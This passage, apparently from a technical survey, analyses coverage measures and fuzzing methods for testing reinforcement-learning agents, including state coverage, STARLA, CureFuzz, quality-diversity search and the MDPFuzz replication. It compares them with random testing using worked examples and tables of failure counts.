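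The abstract of the DRLFuzz paper doesn't specify what the tool covers, so it isn't clear evidence for neuron coverage. Lin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DRLFuzz, describe it as a white-box method that uses a coverage-guided algorithm and the gradient of the Q-network to alter its inputs. A white-box method needs access to the network, but computing the gradient already requires that, so the coverage could still be of starting states or something else outside the network.

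The gradient also makes it hard to tell how much the coverage contributes. It shows how the network's estimate of future reward changes when the input changes slightly. A tool can use this to move a starting state towards states where the estimate is low, which is a sensible way to look for failures even without a coverage measure. Isolating the effect of coverage would require rerunning the tool with the same gradient steps but choosing at random which inputs to keep. Li and colleagues raised the same doubt about coverage-guided tools for classifiers.

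Wan and colleagues measure diversity as the average distance between pairs of failing cases, which can rise even when the failures become less varied. Ten failures spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean pairwise distance of 0.41. If five are at 0 and five at 1, the mean rises to 0.56, although there are now only two different failures. An increase of a few per cent could therefore come from more variety or from a few clusters that lie further apart.

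Other papers, like the one that introduced MDPFuzz, use "coverage" to mean something clearly outside the network. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) describes gaps in the trained network's coverage, but these gaps arise from incomplete coverage of the state space.

Other studies examine the neurons but not the tests. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) studied activity inside an agent's policy network and disabled parts of it to understand the agent's behaviour. The FalsifAI search described earlier did use neuron coverage to look for failures, with mixed results.

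### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply the design of the classifier studies to one trained agent. It would draw random test sets with the same number of episodes and check whether the sets that activate more neurons also contain more failures.

Running 500 sets of 1,000 episodes would take a manageable amount of computing time. At the speed Kang and colleagues measured for Mountain Car, it would take just under ten hours, plus the time needed to record neuron activations. At their agent's failure rate of about 1.1 per cent, each set would contain about 11 failures on average.

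Choosing the size of the sets is harder. With 1,000 episodes per set, nearly every set may activate the same neurons, leaving no differences in coverage to compare. Sets of ten episodes would probably differ more, but about 90 per cent of them would contain no failures.

An agent that fails more often would make small sets of episodes usable. The Cart Pole agent that Zolfagharian and colleagues tested is a good candidate, because it let the cart run off the track in about a third of random episodes (1,789 of 5,441 on average). A set of ten episodes would contain about three failures, and 500 such sets would need 5,000 episodes.

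## Covering states, actions and trajectories instead of neurons

One reply to the complaint that neuron coverage misses behaviour is to ignore the neurons and count what the agent does. In the earlier driving example, states A and B turned on all three hidden units, but the weak-braking policy passed both tests and failed in state G, where the car is at the bend and going fast. Suppose a tester cuts position and speed in half at 0.5, which makes four cells:

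| | *x* below 0.5 | *x* above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* above 0.5 | B | G |
| *v* below 0.5 | F | A |

A and B fill two of the four cells, and G is in one of the empty ones, so the tester has a reason to run a test there. The cells also separate the safe episode (B, then A) from the crash (F, then G), although the two have the same neuron coverage. The method can still miss the crash, because a test at *x* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.9 would also fill G's cell, and by then the car is past the bend.

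State coverage measures how much of the state space the agent's episodes have visited. Unlike structural coverage of the network, it can be computed from a log of states even if the agent is a lookup table or a human player.

State coverage and neuron coverage are easy to confuse in the literature. Guo and colleagues list state-based criteria for agents in the same table as Trujillo's neuron coverage. *DeepCruiser* (2018) also defines "state coverage", but it counts the internal states of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next. "Boundary" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the edges of a variable's range, but in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022), boundary states are points where a search for a solution had to backtrack.

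### Six criteria for states and actions

Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed a set of these criteria in *Multi-granularity coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning systems* (2024). As Guo and colleagues describe them, all six use the ranges of states and actions that the agent explored in training:

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| State boundary coverage | The edges of the state space |
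| k-multisection state coverage | Equal sections of the state space |
| Action boundary coverage | The edges of the action space |
| k-multisection action coverage | Equal sections of the action space |
| State-action coverage | Every possible pair of a state and an action |
| Optimized state coverage | Sections of single state variables, of pairs, or of larger groups |

The last criterion is *t*-way coverage applied to the states in an episode.

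For Mountain Car, take the full ranges of position and velocity and cut each into three. Starting at rest at −0.5, the two-line policy swings the car right, then left at up to 0.033 per step, then right again to the flag. A tick marks each cell that the car enters:

| | Position −1.2 to −0.6 | −0.6 to 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity above 0.023 (fast, to the right) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Between −0.023 and 0.023 (slow) | ✓ | ✓ | |
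| Below −0.023 (fast, to the left) | ✓ | ✓ | |

State coverage is 7/9 in the first episode. In the second, the policy has actions 0 and 2 swapped, so it pushes against the car's motion. The car rocks slightly near the bottom of the valley for all 200 steps and never leaves the central cell, so coverage is 1/9. State coverage therefore distinguishes the two policies, although statement, branch and condition coverage were complete for both.

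Other criteria give these scores for the same two episodes:

| Criterion | Elements | Two-line policy | Swapped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State boundary | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| State sections | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Actions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| State-action pairs | 27 | 9 | 2 |
| Single state variables | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The scores reflect the policy more than the tests. A thousand more default starts could raise the swapped policy's state coverage to 2/9 at most, because the agent stays near where it starts. The good policy never enters the two empty cells from a default start either. Those cells represent states where the car is on the right-hand slope and moving slowly or rolling back, so an agent that nearly reached the flag and slid down again would fill them. A less capable agent could therefore have higher state coverage after the same tests.

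Full state-action coverage is not desirable. The two-line policy never chooses to do nothing, and it never pushes a fast-moving car against its direction of travel. Even if it entered all nine cells, it would cover only 12 of the 27 state-action pairs, and it is right to avoid most of the other 15.

State-action coverage also fails to separate the two policies in the cell they share. Both push left at some steps and right at others, so they cover the same two state-action pairs there. The cell includes slow motion in both directions, so coverage does not show that one policy pushes with the motion and the other against it. Dividing velocity into four sections instead of three would put a boundary at zero, and the two policies would then have no pairs in common.

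### Approximate Pseudo-Coverage

A state with dozens of variables has too many cells to count directly. Kusari, who argues that developers rely on random simulation and assume that it covers the state space, proposed Approximate Pseudo-Coverage for this problem. It has three steps:

1. Project the visited states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
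2. Lay a grid over the result.
3. Divide the number of occupied cells by the total number of cells.

The user sets the cell size, which can greatly change the score. If the projection has 100 points, each in its own cell of a 10-by-10 grid, coverage is 100 per cent. On a 20-by-20 grid over the same area, the same points occupy 100 of 400 cells, so coverage is 25 per cent.

The projection discards information as well. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the size of a gap on the map is weak evidence of how different the missing states are. It also arranges all the points together, so adding new episodes can move the old ones. A tester comparing two test sets should therefore project them together. Kusari tried the measure on Cart Pole and highway driving, and calls it "pseudo" because it is not actual coverage.

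### Abstract states in STARLA

The search tool STARLA groups states by how the agent values them. Its targets are deep Q-networks. Zolfagharian and colleagues put two states into one abstract state if, for every action *a*, the network's reward estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) round up to the same multiple of a number *d*:

⌈*Q*(*s*₁, *a*)/*d*⌉ = ⌈*Q*(*s*₂, *a*)/*d*⌉

Suppose the estimates for left, nothing and right are (−42.3, −41.8, −40.6) in one state and (−42.9, −41.1, −40.2) in another. With *d* = 1, both round up to (−42, −41, −40), so the states count as the same. With *d* = 0.5, they count as different, because −42.3 becomes −42 and −42.9 becomes −42.5.

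Fixed buckets are more convenient than a rule that matches any two states whose estimates differ by less than a set limit, because that rule doesn't sort states into clear groups. With a limit of 1, an estimate of 0 matches 0.6 and 0.6 matches 1.2, but 0 doesn't match 1.2.

STARLA then uses the abstract states as follows:

1. It collects episodes from training and from random runs of the finished agent. Later training episodes have a higher chance of selection, because they are closer to the final policy.
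2. It replaces every state with its abstract state.
3. It turns each episode into a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each abstract state that occurs in it.
4. It trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from this list whether the episode contains a failure.
5. A genetic algorithm combines and alters episodes, favouring those with a high predicted chance of failure, a low reward or an agent that was unsure of its actions.

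A coverage tool would also record the list in the third step, but STARLA makes better use of it by learning which entries are associated with failure instead of just counting them.

The tester chooses *d*. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the agent selects the same action in all the states that share an abstract state, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Pushing left has the highest estimate in (−40.2, −40.9, −40.5) and pushing right has the highest in (−40.9, −40.6, −40.1), yet with *d* = 1 all six estimates round up to −40, so the two states share an abstract state.

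The grouping also depends on the agent's own estimates. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider this logical, because two states with the same estimates look the same to the agent. But the agent's failure to tell them apart may be the fault a tester is looking for. If a driving agent doesn't notice a pedestrian in dark clothes, its estimates will be the same as on an empty road, and the abstraction will merge a dangerous situation with a harmless one.

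### Novelty as prediction error in CureFuzz

CureFuzz avoids cells altogether. Its measure of novelty uses two small neural networks that belong to the testing tool, not to the agent. One, the target, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, the tool works through each episode like this:

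1. It feeds a state *s* to both networks.
2. It records the squared difference between their outputs, ‖*T*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)‖², as the state's novelty.
3. It adjusts the predictor to reduce that difference.
4. After the last state, it averages the novelty of all the states in the episode.

The predictor learns to match the target's outputs, which have no meaning in themselves, and does so best for the kinds of state it has been trained on most often. A large error therefore suggests an unfamiliar state. CureFuzz combines this error with an estimate of how likely a starting configuration is to lead to a crash to decide which configuration to alter next. MDPFuzz, which Mazouni and colleagues re-examined, instead estimates how likely an episode's states are, given those already seen.

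The tester has to choose the networks and the scale of the inputs, but not a grid. If one variable is in millimetres and another in kilometres, the first will probably dominate the error. Like Neural Coverage, the score has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Averaging novelty over an episode hides short events. If a robot stumbles for five steps in a 200-state episode, those five states might have a novelty of 1 and the other 195 a novelty of 0.01. The average would be about 0.035, which is lower than the score of an uneventful episode with a novelty of 0.04 throughout.

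The published algorithm takes each state on its own and predicts only the target network's output. The paper's introduction instead describes the mechanism as predicting the states that follow a scenario, which would make it sensitive to how one state leads to another.

### Behaviour descriptors in quality-diversity search

A third approach summarizes a whole episode in a few numbers. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted quality-diversity search, a family of methods for finding many good solutions that differ in how they work. They argue that a tester needs varied failures rather than as many failures as possible. These are the numbers, called behaviour descriptors, that they used for three tasks:

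| Task | First descriptor | Second descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | Horizontal position at first contact with the ground | Vertical speed at first contact |
| BipedalWalker | Position relative to the goal, averaged over the episode | Body angle, averaged over the episode |
| Taxi (driving a passenger across a grid) | Actions taken to pick up the passenger | Actions taken to drop the passenger off |

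Each pair of descriptors defines a grid of 50 by 50 cells. One of the two algorithms they tried, MAP-Elites, fills it like this:

1. It alters a starting configuration that is already in the grid.
2. It runs the agent from the new start and records the descriptors, the total reward and whether the agent failed.
3. It finds the cell for those descriptors. If the cell is empty, or the new episode has a lower reward than the one stored there, it stores the new episode.

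Low reward counts as high quality here because the aim is to find failures. The procedure requires a deterministic simulator, which Mazouni and colleagues ensured by holding its randomness fixed. Otherwise, the same start could belong in several cells.

Two descriptors make 2,500 cells, a manageable number for the budget of 5,000 tests, but they discard nearly all the detail of the episode. A robot that leans forward by 0.2 radians for half an episode and back by 0.2 for the other half has an average body angle of zero, the same as a robot that stays upright throughout.

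People choose the descriptors by hand, which is an advantage if the tester knows what matters. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes them as dimensions of interest to the user. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors on BipedalWalker. Their other algorithm, Novelty Search, looks for new behaviour and ignores reward. Depending on the pair, it found from about 20 per cent fewer failures than random testing to 90 per cent more. The results of MAP-Elites varied less, which they attribute to its reliance on reward.

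### The same cells in a different order

If the policy and simulator are deterministic and the state is complete, each state has only one successor. Two episodes then can't visit exactly the same states in a different order, unless they go round the same loop from different starting points. They can appear to do so when a coverage measure merges states or omits information about them.

Suppose a tester counts only the squares the taxi visits in Taxi. In one episode, the taxi goes from a junction to the passenger, back to the junction, on to the destination and back to the junction. In another, it visits the destination before the passenger. Both episodes cover the same squares, but in the second the taxi reaches the destination empty. If it tries to drop off a passenger there, Mazouni and colleagues' oracle classifies the attempt as a failure.

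A STARLA-style list of visited squares would be the same for both episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that their lists ignore order and might predict failures less well because of it, but they describe their predictions for Cart Pole and Mountain Car as highly accurate. That is good evidence that the lists work for those two tasks, but in both, a few states, such as a pole leaning too far, may be enough to predict the outcome.

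The obvious fix is to count transitions as well as states. DeepStellar, another tool for recurrent networks in Guo and colleagues' survey, does this with abstract states, and a tester could do the same with an agent's states. A taxi that drives straight from the passenger to the destination would then cover different transitions than one that drives the other way. But counting transitions doesn't distinguish the two episodes above, because both contain the same four moves: from the junction to the passenger and back, and from the junction to the destination and back.

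Recording whether the passenger is aboard does separate them. On the 18-by-13 map that Mazouni and colleagues used, this doubles the number of cells from 234 to 468, which is still manageable. Their own descriptors also capture the order, since they count the actions before the pick-up and then those before the drop-off. In both cases, someone had to know that the order of these two events mattered.

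### A variable missing from the state

Suppose a driving agent's log contains only the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The agent starts to brake when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 45 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road, the car decelerates at 5 metres per second squared and stops with 5 metres to spare. On a wet road, it decelerates at only 4 metres per second squared and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

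A dry-road episode and a wet-road episode that start at the same speed and distance fall in the same cell, however small the cells are. If dry-road tests have already covered every combination of speed and distance, the wet-road crash adds nothing to the coverage score, so the score gives the tester no reason to run the wet-road test. The logged state isn't Markov because it omits the road surface, which affects the next speed along with the present speed, the distance and the agent's action.

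A tester who controls the simulator can add the road surface to the log, even if the agent never receives it. When nobody knows which variable is missing, recording pairs of successive states may help, since a sequence of speeds shows how well the brakes grip. But this turns two variables into four, so with ten sections each, the number of cells rises from 100 to 10,000.

The other measures have the same problem. CureFuzz computes novelty from whatever state it receives. STARLA's abstract states depend on estimates from an agent that may not detect the wet road.

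### Two crashes in one cell

The Lunar Lander descriptors put two crashes in the same cell if the spacecraft touch the ground at the same place and with the same vertical speed, even when a developer would probably treat the crashes as separate problems. For example, one spacecraft may be tilted and fall over, while the other lands upright but then slides towards the pad and hits a ridge.

MAP-Elites makes this worse because it keeps only one episode per cell. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general rule that a new solution replaces the old one if it is fitter. Here, the grid would keep only the crash with the lower reward. A tester can avoid losing the other crash by keeping a separate record of every failure, but then needs another way to sort them.

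Conversely, one weakness can fill many cells. Mazouni and colleagues also measured variety by the distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours. In Lunar Lander, quality-diversity search found failures spread over many cells, but their final states were close together. The researchers interpret this as the spacecraft first landing in various places and then repeatedly crashing on the same edge of the terrain.

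The number of cells with a failure can therefore be higher or lower than the number of distinct weaknesses. Final states aren't a reliable guide either, since a robot can end up in the same fallen position for several reasons.

### Choosing the size of a cell

Smaller cells would separate some of these cases. In Mountain Car, a third policy that always pushes right also scores 1/9, because the car rocks gently within the same central cell where it trembles under the swapped policy. A finer grid would distinguish the two. But on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, even a successful episode of 200 steps can't cover more than about 2 per cent, and starting another episode slightly further left would add many new cells without showing anything new about the policy. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did for configurations. Quality-diversity search has the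 same limit, since two more descriptors would turn its 2,500 cells into 6.25 million.

The most useful boundaries probably come from the task rather than from equal division. For the car at the bend, a tester could check only whether the car is in the bend and whether it is above the bend's speed limit. This makes four cells, and every case in the cell for speeding in the bend is a failure. This approach works because someone has written down what the car must not do, much as aviation engineers derive their tests from requirements. It would work for the wet road only if someone had thought to include rain.

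## Coverage-guided testing against random testing

The number of tests needed to cover a grid of cells grows with every variable the tester adds, but the number random testing needs to find a failure depends only on how often the agent fails. As a baseline for coverage-guided methods, random testing therefore works well in high dimensions, and it needs no computation beyond running the tests.

### How many random tests it takes

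If a random test fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure needs this probability to be 0.05 or lower, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, this gives 598 tests. The table applies the formula to agents whose failure rates researchers have measured:

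| Agent | Measured by | Settings varied | Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Kang and colleagues | 63 | 7.2% | 41 |
| BipedalWalker | Kang | 15 | 1.6% | 186 |
| Mountain Car | Kang | 1 | 1.1% | 271 |
| Lunar Lander | Mazouni and colleagues | 2 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Humanoid | Lin and colleagues | 47 | 0.112% | about 2,670 |
| Mountain Car | Lin | 2 | 0.056% | about 5,350 |

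The CARLA agent has the most settings, 63, but needs the fewest tests, which take about 12 minutes of simulation. Covering even the coarsest grid over those settings would take 9 × 10¹⁸ tests.

Extra dimensions slow random testing only if they make failures rarer. The crash described earlier, which needs four conditions at once, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Finding it takes about 30,000 random tests, or six days in CARLA. A fifth condition of the same kind would raise that to two months, but a hundred settings unrelated to the crash would not change it.

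The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. After 598 random tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. No coverage percentage supports a claim like that. The claim holds only for the distribution that the tests came from, though. The formula also gives the number of tests needed to find at least one failure, not one of every kind. A weakness that causes 1 per cent of failures takes a hundred times as many tests to find.

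### When dividing the inputs helps

Partition testing divides the possible inputs into classes and runs at least one test from each. Coverage criteria do this implicitly, because an input either exercises a given element or doesn't. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, summarize the older comparisons with random testing. Duran and Ntafos found, to general surprise, that the two approaches reveal similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments under varied conditions, and partition testing always performed slightly better. Weyuker and Jeng then found that the result depends on the failure rate within each class, and that partition testing does best when the inputs in each class either all fail or all pass.

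A small example shows how much this matters. An agent fails from 1 per cent of starting states, and the tester can run 100 tests. If the tester draws them at random, the chance of seeing a failure is 63 per cent. If the tester instead makes 100 classes of equal size and runs one test in each, the chance depends on where the failures are:

| Location of the failures | Chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
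| 1% of every class | 63% |
| 10% of each of ten classes | 65% |
| Half of each of two classes | 75% |
| The whole of one class | 100% |

With classes of equal size, partition testing never does worse than random testing, but it does much better only if the class boundaries closely match where the failures occur. With unequal classes it can do worse. If the tester spends 50 of the 100 tests on a class that holds 1 per cent of the starts and no failures, the chance of finding a failure drops to about 40 per cent.

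Activation patterns are poor classes by this standard because a policy can act correctly in one state and wrongly in another with the same pattern, as the weak-braking policy did in states B and G.

### How much time guidance can take

Good classes are not enough if finding them takes too long. Böhme and Paul compare random testing, at one unit of time per test, with an idealized systematic method that takes *c* units per test. Its classes are perfect, each containing only inputs that reveal the same error or none, and it never tests a class twice. They define a confidence of *x* as having tested classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. To reach that confidence sooner than random testing, the systematic method must satisfy

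*c* < 1 / (e*x*(1 − *x*))

For 90 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.09, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. In the simulations, it usually had to be considerably faster than that.

The case of equal classes shows why. Covering 90 per cent of *N* classes takes about 2.3*N* random tests, as with the grid cells earlier, but only 0.9*N* systematic ones. The systematic method can therefore spend up to about 2.6 times (2.3/0.9) as long on each test before it becomes slower overall, which makes the limit 26 milliseconds instead of 41. The limit is higher when a few classes are huge and many are tiny, because most random tests then fall in the huge ones.

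The number of failures a tool finds in a fixed time is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that fail. If a coverage-guided tool runs *c* times fewer tests than random testing in that time, its tests must fail more than *c* times as often to find more failures, whatever kind of coverage it uses.

### Coverage as a probability density

The best-studied coverage-guided tool for agents is the one that Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced. It works like this:

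1. It draws starting states at random and runs the agent from each. It also runs the agent from a slightly altered copy of each start and records the change in total reward as the start's sensitivity.
2. It picks a start from this pool, favouring high sensitivity, alters it and runs the agent again.
3. If the agent fails, it records the new start as a failure. If the agent passes, it adds the new start to the pool when the reward was lower than before or when the episode's states were unfamiliar.

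The unfamiliarity rule in step 3 is the coverage guidance, which Pang and colleagues compare to code coverage in ordinary fuzzing. To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz fits two Gaussian mixture models, each a weighted sum of bell curves. One estimates how densely past episodes fill each part of the state space, and the other does the same for pairs of successive states. For an episode with states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ₋₁, coverage is

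*d* = *p*(*s*₀) × [*p*(*s*₀, *s*₁)/*p*(*s*₀)] × … × [*p*(*s*ₘ₋₂, *s*ₘ₋₁)/*p*(*s*ₘ₋₂)]

Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is given the present one, which relies on the Markov property. A low *d* means the episode is unlike those already seen, so here a tester looks for low coverage values.

The formula does not refer to neurons. Pang and colleagues argue that a single odd decision, which earlier tools would have reported as an error, seldom matters. In 1,000 runs of a driving agent, they forced the steering fully left or right in some of each run's 100 frames. The car never crashed when they forced one frame, and it crashed in only 11.5 per cent of runs when they forced half of them.

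The formula uses densities, which, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1 and depend on the units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres, for example, divides every density by 100. Small differences also compound over an episode. Multiplying 200 factors of 0.9 gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, while multiplying 200 factors of 1.1 gives about 2 × 10⁸. Mazouni and colleagues found that most coverage values were close to either zero or infinity, so the measure separates familiar episodes from unfamiliar ones only crudely.

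Pang and colleagues reported 598 crashes across five agents in 12-hour runs, and more crashes with the coverage rule than without it. They also found that crashes came with distinctive neuron activity. A detector trained on that activity scored above 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is some evidence that a policy's neurons carry information about approaching failure. But the detector had learned from examples which activity went with crashes, so its score doesn't show that activating more neurons finds more failures.

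### The replication of MDPFuzz

Mazouni and colleagues checked the claim about coverage in two ways. They first fixed serious bugs in the original code and reran it. In Coop Navi, where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the tool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator then changed that state during the episode, so the pool filled with final states. In BipedalWalker, about 20 per cent of the alterations had no effect.

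Also, only BipedalWalker had a version of the code without coverage guidance, and that version still computed coverage. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about the missing versions, the original team suggested disabling only the line that uses coverage. The program would then still compute coverage, which would slow it down for no benefit. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison was made this way.

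After the repairs, the version without coverage found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks. MDPFuzz found more on CARLA, although the version without coverage ran the same number of tests there in two-thirds of the time. On Coop Navi, MDPFuzz did better only before the bugs were fixed, which suggests that the bugs were present during the original evaluation.

They then rewrote both versions from the published description, added three tasks and included random testing. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, with five repetitions, or three for CARLA. Counting tests instead of hours removes the disadvantage of slow computation, so the comparison isolates how well each method chooses its tests:

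| Comparison | What it isolates | Result on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer without coverage against random testing | Feedback from reward and sensitivity | More failures on six, a tie on Lunar Lander |
| MDPFuzz against the fuzzer without coverage | The coverage rule | No more failures on any task |

The version without coverage found 175 per cent more failures on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and 33 per cent more on CARLA. The two versions had similar results on the other tasks. Mazouni and colleagues also tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two parameters, and found no setting that would justify using coverage.

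Coverage guidance more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is so slow that the extra computation adds little. To find as many failures as the simpler version in a fixed time budget, MDPFuzz would therefore have needed to find more than twice as many per test, but it found no more per test.

The coverage rule may do harm because it fills the pool with starts that are unusual but not close to failing. The tool uses some of its tests to alter these starts, which leaves fewer tests near known weaknesses. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

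The results on CARLA and Lunar Lander are less clear. On CARLA, coverage-guided testing did better than random testing with the repaired code but worse with the rewritten version. The original code differed from its published description, for example by capping each fraction in the formula at 1, and each experiment ran CARLA only three times. The tie on Lunar Lander is weak evidence. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 5,000 random tests find 25 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a modest advantage would be hard to detect.

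Still, a map of four million evenly spaced starts showed that the Lunar Lander failures cluster in certain regions. Mazouni and colleagues had expected the fuzzers to exploit this, but feedback evidently doesn't always lead a fuzzer to such regions.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

A larger comparison by Kang and colleagues, from July 2026, gave every method the same time instead of the same number of tests. Besides random testing and MDPFuzz, it included quality-diversity search, CureFuzz with its prediction-error measure of novelty, and two methods that are new here. G-Model generates starting configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz cuts an episode short if its states resemble those of earlier episodes. These are the average numbers of crashes over five runs:

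| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing beat four of its five competitors on Mountain Car and BipedalWalker. The rule for a fixed time budget explains how a method can choose better tests and still lose. It wins if the second number in a row is higher than the first:

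| Method and task | Times fewer tests than random | Times as many crashes per test | Total crashes against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, BipedalWalker | 1.24 | 1.83 | +49% |
| MDPFuzz, CARLA | 1.25 | 2.30 | +85% |
| Quality-diversity, BipedalWalker | 3.37 | 3.07 | −9% |
| Quality-diversity, CARLA | 1.09 | 1.36 | +24% |
| G-Model, CARLA | 1.00 | 1.20 | +20% |
| CureFuzz, Mountain Car | 7.25 | 1.33 | −82% |
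| SeqDivFuzz, BipedalWalker | 60.0 | 0.73 | −99% |

Relative to random testing, quality-diversity search chose tests much better on BipedalWalker than on CARLA. It still lost to random testing on BipedalWalker because a random test there takes only 0.1 seconds, and the search added about 0.23 seconds to each test. The same delay would reduce the number of 18-second CARLA tests run in a given time by about 1 per cent.

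Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical as tasks become more complex. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well: guidance is worthwhile when the simulator is slow. CARLA is both the most complex of the three tasks and by far the slowest, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Testing on a complex task with a fast simulator would show which one is right.

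CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran few tests partly because their computation is slow and partly because they discard starting configurations aggressively. Both ran out of configurations within four hours on Mountain Car and eight hours on BipedalWalker. In every BipedalWalker run, CureFuzz began with 1,000 configurations and found exactly 1,000 crashes, so it may have been limited to one crash per configuration. Random testing would have found more than 5,000 crashes in eight hours.

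SeqDivFuzz relies mainly on state coverage, so its results are the most direct evidence about coverage guidance. On BipedalWalker and CARLA, it found fewer failures per test than random testing did, so slowness alone doesn't explain its poor results. Kang and colleagues suggest that coverage has little to do with crashes, citing Trujillo's study and the replication of MDPFuzz. Trujillo's study gives little support for this, because Trujillo's team didn't use coverage to choose tests. SeqDivFuzz may also do badly because it cuts short familiar episodes, which can prevent crashes that would have happened later.

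### Whether the winning tool used coverage

MDPFuzz did best on all three tasks, but it is unclear whether this result supports coverage guidance. Kang and colleagues describe MDPFuzz as a tool that measures coverage with Gaussian mixtures. However, they used the updated version because, according to the replication, simpler rules often work better. They don't state explicitly whether that version still computes coverage.

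The tool's speed suggests that it doesn't compute coverage. On BipedalWalker, it ran 359,301 tests, 81 per cent as many as random testing. In the replication, computing coverage more than doubled the running time on this task, so a version with coverage should have run fewer than half as many tests as random testing. Measuring sensitivity takes extra runs of the agent, which could by itself account for the 19 per cent shortfall. Kang and colleagues also credit the tool's success to its lightweight design and describe its guidance as driven by sensitivity.

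Different hardware or a faster implementation could weaken this inference, but the best tool in the comparison was most likely the fuzzer without coverage. If so, its 49 per cent advantage on BipedalWalker came from feedback, which is consistent with the replication.

### Counting crashes

The size of these gains depends on what counts as a separate crash. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting configuration or the trajectory differs. When the settings are continuous, almost any two crashes differ in this way. If a robot falls the same way from two starts a millimetre apart, that counts as two crashes. This favours fuzzers, which make small changes to promising starts, over random testing, which rarely draws two starts that close together.

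They do apply a strict check for impossible tests, counting a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeds from the same start. On CARLA, the second policy fails from 2.5 per cent of random configurations, so the check may discard some genuine failures of the agent.

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues sorted the crashes into clusters, once by starting configuration and once by trajectory. These are the average numbers of trajectory clusters:

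| Method | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.4 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, which fell into two clusters, while random testing found 157, which fell into about six. A developer looking for different weaknesses might prefer random testing's shorter list. MDPFuzz's crashes could all be variations on a single problem, because the method for choosing the number of clusters compares each crash with those in other clusters and so probably can't return fewer than two.

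Covering more of the configuration space also did not produce more kinds of fall on BipedalWalker. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting configurations, with eight clusters against two for every other method, but its trajectories received the minimum score for variety.

Variety may matter more when developers use the crashes to retrain the agent. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes and then ran all six methods again. SeqDivFuzz found by far the fewest crashes, but only retraining on its crashes made the agent harder for every method to break. After that retraining, random testing found 17.5 per cent fewer crashes. Retraining on quality-diversity crashes cut that method's count by 41.5 per cent but raised random testing's by 15.1 per cent. The SeqDivFuzz result is the study's best evidence for a method based on state coverage, but it comes from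 one task, and the retrained agent still failed from 1.6 per cent of a fixed set of random configurations, the same as before.

### The spread of the CARLA results

Some of the differences between methods are too small to trust. On CARLA, the number of crashes varied enormously from run to run, so five runs give only a rough average. The standard error below estimates how far chance could typically shift the difference from random testing:

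| Method on CARLA | Average crashes | Standard deviation | Lead over random | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 7 | | |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 160 | 134 | 72 |
| Quality-diversity search | 195 | 133 | 38 | 60 |
| G-Model | 188 | 18 | 31 | 9 |

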